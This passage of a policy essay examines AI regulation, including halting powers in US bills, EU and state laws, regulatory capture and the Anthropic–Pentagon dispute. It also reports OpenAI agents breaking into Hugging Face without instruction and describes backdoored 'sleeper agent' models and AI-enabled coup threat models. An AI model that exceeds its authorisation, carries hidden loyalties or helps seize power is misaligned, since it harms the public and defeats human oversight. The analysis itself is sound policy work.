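Some founders of smaller companies fear that regulation will protect the largest ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also objected that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

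Supporters of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act reply that it leaves most small companies alone. They noted in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill's heavier duties depend on how much a company spends on AI. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. This answers the worry about costs well, but it does not address Le Pogam's worry about who writes the rules.

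President Trump's main objection to regulation is that it could help China. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. If the wait delayed each new model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead every time. A week-long safety test would use up far less. Amodei would combine his rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, but nobody knows whether these would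 slow Chinese developers as much as his rules would slow American ones.

### The powers a regulator needs

A regulator needs five main powers, and each one is of limited use without the others:

1. Demanding information tells the regulator which models exist and what has gone wrong with them.
2. Inspection lets it check the company's answers.
3. Ordering changes lets it do something about what it finds.
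4. Halting a model stops the danger while the two sides argue about the changes.
5. Fines make it expensive to ignore the other four.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious concern about large-scale risks, the Commission can require the developer to reduce them. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

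However, the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts research and testing done before a model's release there. The Commission might therefore have had little authority over a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers also have until August 2027 to make their older models comply.

American states have chosen much lighter rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar transparency law, and Anthropic backed all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

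| Power | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Documents and data on request | Published frameworks and reports, and serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours |
| Inspect | The Commission or its experts can evaluate a model | No power to test models | No power to test models |
| Order changes | Yes | Only by penalising a company that breaks its own framework or the reporting rules | Much the same as California |
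| Halt a model | Can restrict or withdraw it in the EU | No | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion (3% of revenue), and California's would be $1 million (0.002%). As in the inspection game, a fine smaller than the gain from breaking a rule isn't enough to deter companies. A developer that could save $200 million by breaking a California rule might do so and pay the $1 million, unless the bad publicity deterred it.

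The states have been cautious for political reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a law changes little at first, but it makes it harder for a company to abandon those practices later.

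### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. Instead it has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
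2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and gives the government none of the five powers.

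The wording also leaves a lot to the signatories. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for calling for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and still claim to have met its commitment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter standards would probably bring it business. But she is right about the gap, and the word "independent" is just as vague in the commitment about board committees.

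The accord may still do some good. It covers training as well as release, which the EU's law mostly does not. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited the accord when announcing its four embedded assessors in November. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Proposals for a federal law differ most over the power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the procedure:

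- The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, which lasts up to 45 days.
- A final order needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
- The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
- Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

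In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could stop a model. According to Wiblin, the department would also have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. Wiblin also said that an order would expire after 45 days, and that the department would then have to prove its whole case again.

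Amodei's outline of 30 November is broader and vaguer. It would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They could also block a model that passed a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. A qualified agency would set those levels, and Amodei proposed no figures for them.

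| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators |
| Reason for halting it | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, but only for a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outpace safeguards |
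| Protection against misuse | Short orders that the developer can challenge | Short orders that need a judge's approval first | "Clear procedures", not yet worked out |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the high threshold in Anthropic's draft, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and SB 53 use the same figures. Wiblin doubted that a 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent under Anthropic's draft, which requires the danger to be "present or impending". The FRONTIER Act uses the same words, so it shares this ambiguity.

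Timing matters more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model stops when its developer receives the order, and any argument about the order comes afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the argument comes before the model stops. Agents can do a lot of damage while that argument goes on. In July, OpenAI's agents took less than a week to break into Hugging Face.

Both bills would also let only one federal department halt a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would not need the agreement of the official who runs AI security. Fewer people could then misuse the power, but if the secretary refused to act, perhaps under pressure from the industry or the president, no one else in the executive branch could step in. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the court as well.

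Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall over time. If it does, the law will not cover some dangerous models.

### Anthropic's defence and its critics

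Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft after it leaked. He said that lawmakers had asked Anthropic to put ideas it had been promoting since June into legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement with his own replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to block models is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do in workplace safety emergencies. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

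In June the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who later criticised Anthropic's lobbying, at first called its draft bill "pretty reasonable". He said that even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers and less rule-making if they did not trust the executive branch, because those are the powers a president could most easily abuse to target a company he or she disliked.

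Critics replied that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He also objected to a clause that seemed meant to stop states from halting models.

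The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock expected them to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, although Anthropic had argued in 2025 that regulators should be able to update their rules.

Distrust of the executive is a good reason for court review and expiring orders, but a much weaker reason to let evaluators certify themselves, because a president can't use evaluators' qualifications to punish a company. The FRONTIER Act also addresses the risk of abuse by giving developers a quick appeal, without making the government wait for a judge.

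Anthropic said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline goes further. Government agencies or licensed assessors would do the testing, and states could pass stricter laws in many areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

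Some critics thought the outline still fell short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the industry could get "dangerously close" to AI that improves itself without human involvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that judging models one by one could work, because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. They feared that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, giving the regulator more power to block models would not help much, because it would not know which ones to block.

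### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

States can act without Congress. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

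By then eight states were suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted in October that they had asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If a judge agreed, the states would have halted development even though no law gives a regulator that power.

A lawsuit under existing law can give the state a rough version of most of the five powers. The state can demand documents and testimony, and a judge can order changes or impose penalties. Bonta is an elected state official, so neither the president nor the commerce secretary can order him to drop the case.

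But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, can take years and covers only the companies a prosecutor chooses to sue. Judges also have to apply general laws to unfamiliar technology, and two courts may disagree. A settlement might be quicker and more detailed. In 2025 California and Delaware negotiated conditions on OpenAI's safety committee as part of the company's restructuring, although they had more leverage then because OpenAI wanted them to let the plan go ahead.

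### How regulators come to serve an industry

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, contrary to what most people assumed, which was that regulation protects the public. Industries want regulation because only the state can give them certain things, such as subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Stigler observed that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

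The public lets this happen because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million households $6 each. The public loses $600 million so that the companies can gain $500 million. Few households would study the rule to save $6, but each company would spend millions on lobbyists to gain $100 million.

Stigler's theory explains some cases badly. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most large carriers opposed it. His point about new competitors also fits current AI bills poorly, because their heaviest duties fall on the biggest companies. In AI, capture may look more like a weak federal law that replaces stricter state laws.

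Regulators can be captured when people move between companies and government, because officials may go easy on a company they hope to join. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the Commerce Department's testing centre before it was renamed, and Tarun Chhabra, another Biden administration official. But Trump's staff complained about these hires and saw Anthropic as an obstacle, so recruiting from one administration can hurt a company under the next. Banning such moves would also deprive regulators of people who understand the technology. A cooling-off period, like the one proposed for auditors, seems a sensible compromise.

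A regulator can also become dependent on the companies for information. Mowshowitz warned that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Officials who see only a developer's own measurements may come to judge risks the way the developer does, even if no one has bribed or pressured them.

Lobbying and election spending are easier to see. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta put $65 million into its midterm election campaign on AI, then withdrew $25 million of it.

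Lobbying may have shaped Trump's executive order of June 2026. An earlier draft asked developers to give the government 90 days with new models before release. The final order cut this to 30 days after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new version (Fortune, 2026).

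None of this proves regulatory capture. Thirty days may be enough for a voluntary review, and companies have a right to argue their case. Money doesn't always decide elections either, as the Democrats' victory in November showed.

### The Boeing case

Amodei has named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as a model for regulating AI. Flying is very safe, partly because of the FAA. But the FAA also let Boeing do much of the checking of its own aircraft.

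The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so the law lets it delegate the work to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own staff who approved designs on the FAA's behalf, even though Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House transportation committee investigated and found, in its 2020 final report, that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without properly informing the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

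In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did the checks, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

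The FAA already had all five powers. It could have demanded the missing information, inspected the software, ordered a second sensor or grounded the aircraft earlier. But it had handed over so much of the work to Boeing that it no longer knew enough to use its powers well, and some of its managers had grown used to agreeing with the company.

In December 2020, Congress kept the FAA's system of delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the employees who act for it, and Boeing faces penalties for interfering with them. Private assessors of AI models would be more independent than Boeing's unit, since they would at least work for separate companies. However, an AI regulator would start with less knowledge than the FAA, which could draw on decades of crash investigations. The AI regulator would need enough engineers of its own to repeat some of the assessors' tests and notice when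 a developer had left something out.

### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that the industry could supply some of this expertise. In a July 2026 essay, he proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its tests of frontier models would be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Rubio-Licht reported that the essay prompted the leading developers' talks about an industry body.

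FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must generally join it and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could pay salaries closer to the industry's and update its tests faster than a government agency could.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. This supervision proved necessary in the 1990s, when dealers on the Nasdaq exchange kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which those dealers helped to run, did little about it. In 1996 the commission censured the organisation and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

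An AI body would depend on its members even more than FINRA does. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can expel one without endangering its own budget. A body for frontier developers might have six or seven members, each paying a large share of the costs and aware that it could be the next to fail a test. A company that disliked a result could also leave, unless membership were compulsory.

To work like FINRA, the body would need a law requiring developers to join and a federal agency that could overrule the body's decisions. The Commerce Department's testing centre is the obvious candidate, but on its present budget it would struggle to supervise an organisation funded by the industry's richest companies.

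## Governments as a source of risk

Laws that let officials inspect or halt AI models protect the public only if officials use those powers for that purpose. Governments have their own interests in AI and powers that no company has.

### A regulator with other roles

The US government buys AI models from the companies it oversees. Its armed forces and intelligence services use the models, often in secret. It also promotes the American industry because it wants to stay ahead of China. Each of these roles gives it a reason to be lenient with a developer. A department that depends on a model will hesitate to have it halted, and a president who has promised to win the AI race may not want to hear that the leading company is careless.

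The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it had to both encourage the nuclear industry and license its reactors. Critics complained that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A government can also be too harsh, since it can prosecute people, seize property and ban products. Just Security gave the example of Gabon, which suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information, cyberbullying and the disclosure of personal data. These are real problems, but suspending a whole platform also silences the government's critics there.

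People can complain to the state about a company, but when the state itself harms them, they have to rely on another part of it, such as a court or an ombudsman. In the Netherlands and Australia, automated systems helped officials demand money from people who did not owe it, and those bodies took years to remedy the harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to decide which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. Officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials got no information about why an application had scored so highly. One factor in the score was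 whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

A check could ruin parents financially. They had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent missing receipts for a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands.

The model was only part of the problem. Many families came under suspicion because fraud investigators were looking into their childcare agency, and people wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing rule. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

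In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman criticised this in August 2017 and called for compensation, but could not order it. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, had written in a memo that it had acted unlawfully in the case. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

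Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL did most to expose the scandal, together with two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, who kept asking for documents. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021, more than six years after it stopped benefits for the families at the agency.

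The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using people's nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. A fine like this does little to deter a public body, because the money comes from taxpayers and goes back to the state.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had under-reported their income while receiving welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the numbers differed, the person had to explain why, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, or accept a debt.

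Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If each dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents, the system would claim back A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits, a total of A$6,500 that she did not owe.

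Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 such cases a year. After the national launch in 2016, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging probably did not comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that the debts were invalid. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients never learned of his rulings. The ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 but did not address whether it was lawful. A royal commission later found that the departments involved had misled the ombudsman.

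The courts finally stopped the scheme. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which removed the need for a ruling. Deanna Amato also sued, with the help of a legal aid service, and that November the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis. In July 2023, almost seven years after the national launch, the royal commission explained how this had happened and called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

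Both systems were far simpler than today's AI. Robodebt did arithmetic that would fit in a spreadsheet, and the Dutch model only ranked applications. The Australian government went ahead with Robodebt even though its lawyers had already seen that averaging makes no sense for someone who worked for half the year. A modern model might have flagged the same problem, but better technology would not have corrected the decision to go ahead. It could also let a government apply a bad rule to more people, with fewer staff in a position to object.

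### Anthropic's two limits

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about which uses of AI a company may refuse to allow. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the clearest account of the facts, setting out what neither side disputed.

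American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control.

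The company gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible. For instance, American agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could assemble it into a detailed profile of almost anyone.

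The limits were weaker in practice than one might infer from the argument about them, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department was using it.

The dispute came to a head in early 2026:

- On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".
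- On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders to accept this by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February Dario Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
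- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under two separate laws.

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, signed the memo that justified the designation, describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

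### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had used two laws. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how those rulings relate.

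| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law that covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, because it trains restrictions into Claude |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of a dispute over contract terms |
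| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later chance to object was enough |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on most claims, including those against Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's boycott | Lost, by two votes to one |

The two courts could disagree about the designation because they applied different laws. The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in the department's work, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

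The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and the difference between the laws doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin relied on statements by Hegseth and Trump, and on the government's continued talks with a company it claimed not to trust. The Washington judges pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years before the contract dispute. Both sets of facts would also fit a third explanation, that the department mainly wanted to win a negotiation. That would still be a concern, because it would mean the department used a national security power to get better terms from a supplier.

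Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that the majority's reading would let the government treat any contractor as a risk because it enforced lawful restrictions that officials disliked. National Law Review gave the example of a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

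Anthropic has survived the dispute comfortably, and its November stock-market listing valued it at almost $2 trillion. But it told the California court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller company facing the same threat might have dropped its limits within the three days Hegseth allowed.

### Who decides on lawful military use

The government bases its case on the democratic principle that voters elect the president and Congress, whereas Amodei was not elected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected, at a meeting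 in December 2025, that the department would call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports Trump's policies, made a more moderate version of the argument. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objected to a supplier that the military relies on keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

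Anthropic agrees with much of this. Amodei has said that the military makes operational decisions and that his two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The democratic principle gives the department a good reason to accept that offer, and even Lin, who ruled against the government, said the department was free to choose its suppliers. But the principle does not justify barring every defence contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic.

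The principle also favours Congress over the Pentagon. "All lawful uses" is a less firm standard than it sounds, because its meaning depends on laws that mostly predate this technology, as interpreted by the department's own lawyers. The department made the demand itself, and Hegseth later extended it by memo to all its AI contracts. Congress could vote on whether the army may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and the companies would then have much less reason to set limits of their own.

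Until it does, a company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the government can buy from a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In April, Google, which had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, accepted a similar clause on lawful uses.

*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Michael later described the dispute more broadly, saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "weapons development" and battlefield management. This does not match the undisputed fact in the California case that only the two limits remained by the end of the talks.

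### The argument about AI-enabled coups

A larger worry is that AI could help a few people take over a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company could use AI to seize power, perhaps even in established democracies. The paper describes three ways in which AI would make a coup easier.

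AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs. A coup can fail if enough soldiers refuse to follow orders or enough officials refuse to carry out policies. Repression also takes a lot of staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as many informants. AI systems could do much of this work by reading messages, running offices and controlling drones. Whoever set them up could make them obey one person, even when that person's orders are illegal.

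AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone at an AI developer might train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person's interests. If the army and government agencies then adopted the model, they would be relying on a system that could turn against them. Developers already use their models to help build new ones, so a model with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to its successors.

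A small group could keep the most capable models for itself. With a large enough lead, it could use huge numbers of copies of these models to plan strategy, find weaknesses in computer systems or design weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable. Even the group's overseers might not know what its models could do.

To reduce these risks, Davidson and his colleagues proposed that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities with several overseers. They also wanted armies to avoid depending on a single AI system.

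The first of these proposals may conflict with the September ruling, in which the judges held that restrictions trained into Claude were grounds for calling Anthropic a risk, whatever its motive. The Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, which would exclude a coup. But in a crisis, officials who supported the president would say that his orders were legal, and they would see a model that refused them as a product its supplier had manipulated.

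### Is such a coup feasible?

People still do most of the work of armies and governments. To replace enough of them, a plotter would have to buy drones and robots, connect them to AI and test them, which would take years and be hard to hide. However, many past coups have needed only enough troops to take a few buildings in the capital, so automating part of an army might be enough.

The unreliability of current models also offers some protection against their use in a power grab. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, and a plotter would worry about similar surprises. This protection would weaken as developers got better at controlling their models, which is the aim of most safety research. A model that reliably obeys its operator is safer in most situations but more dangerous if the operator wants to seize power.

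Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can persist. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the trigger was simple. It would be much harder to build a loyalty that had to guide a model through a complicated plot without showing up in any test.

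Exclusive access is less likely while several developers have models of similar quality. A government could still create it by order, and in June 2026 the Trump administration was already deciding which customers could use OpenAI's newest model. The administration cited security reasons, and nothing suggests it planned to seize power, but a less scrupulous government could use the same method.

The main objection is that established democracies already have strong checks. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It found that parliament could act so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

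This case shows that the checks can work, but they worked through people whom AI might one day replace. Soldiers hesitated at the doors of parliament, where drones under the president's control might have gone straight in. This doesn't show how likely a coup is, and coups in rich democracies have been too rare for history to help much. But it is worth watching how many people would still have to agree before a government could use force against its own citizens.

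### What the laws leave out

The main laws on AI do not cover most of the uses that could matter in a coup.

| Rules | What they leave out | Limits of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them | The Act applies again if someone uses the system for policing or civilian work |
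| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | National defence entirely. Countries may also leave out activities that protect their national security | National security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions |
| White House budget office's memo on federal agencies' use of AI (2025) | National security systems | The memo still covers agencies' other uses of AI |

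These gaps exist partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, and because no army wants to register its weapons in a public database. The laws of war also still apply when armies use AI. For example, a commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether or not a computer picks the targets.

But the laws of war offer little protection against surveillance at home. The EU's AI Act does not cover an intelligence service that uses AI to watch its own citizens for national security purposes, and the government usually decides what counts as national security. National surveillance laws may still apply, but many were written when human analysts had to read what an agency collected.

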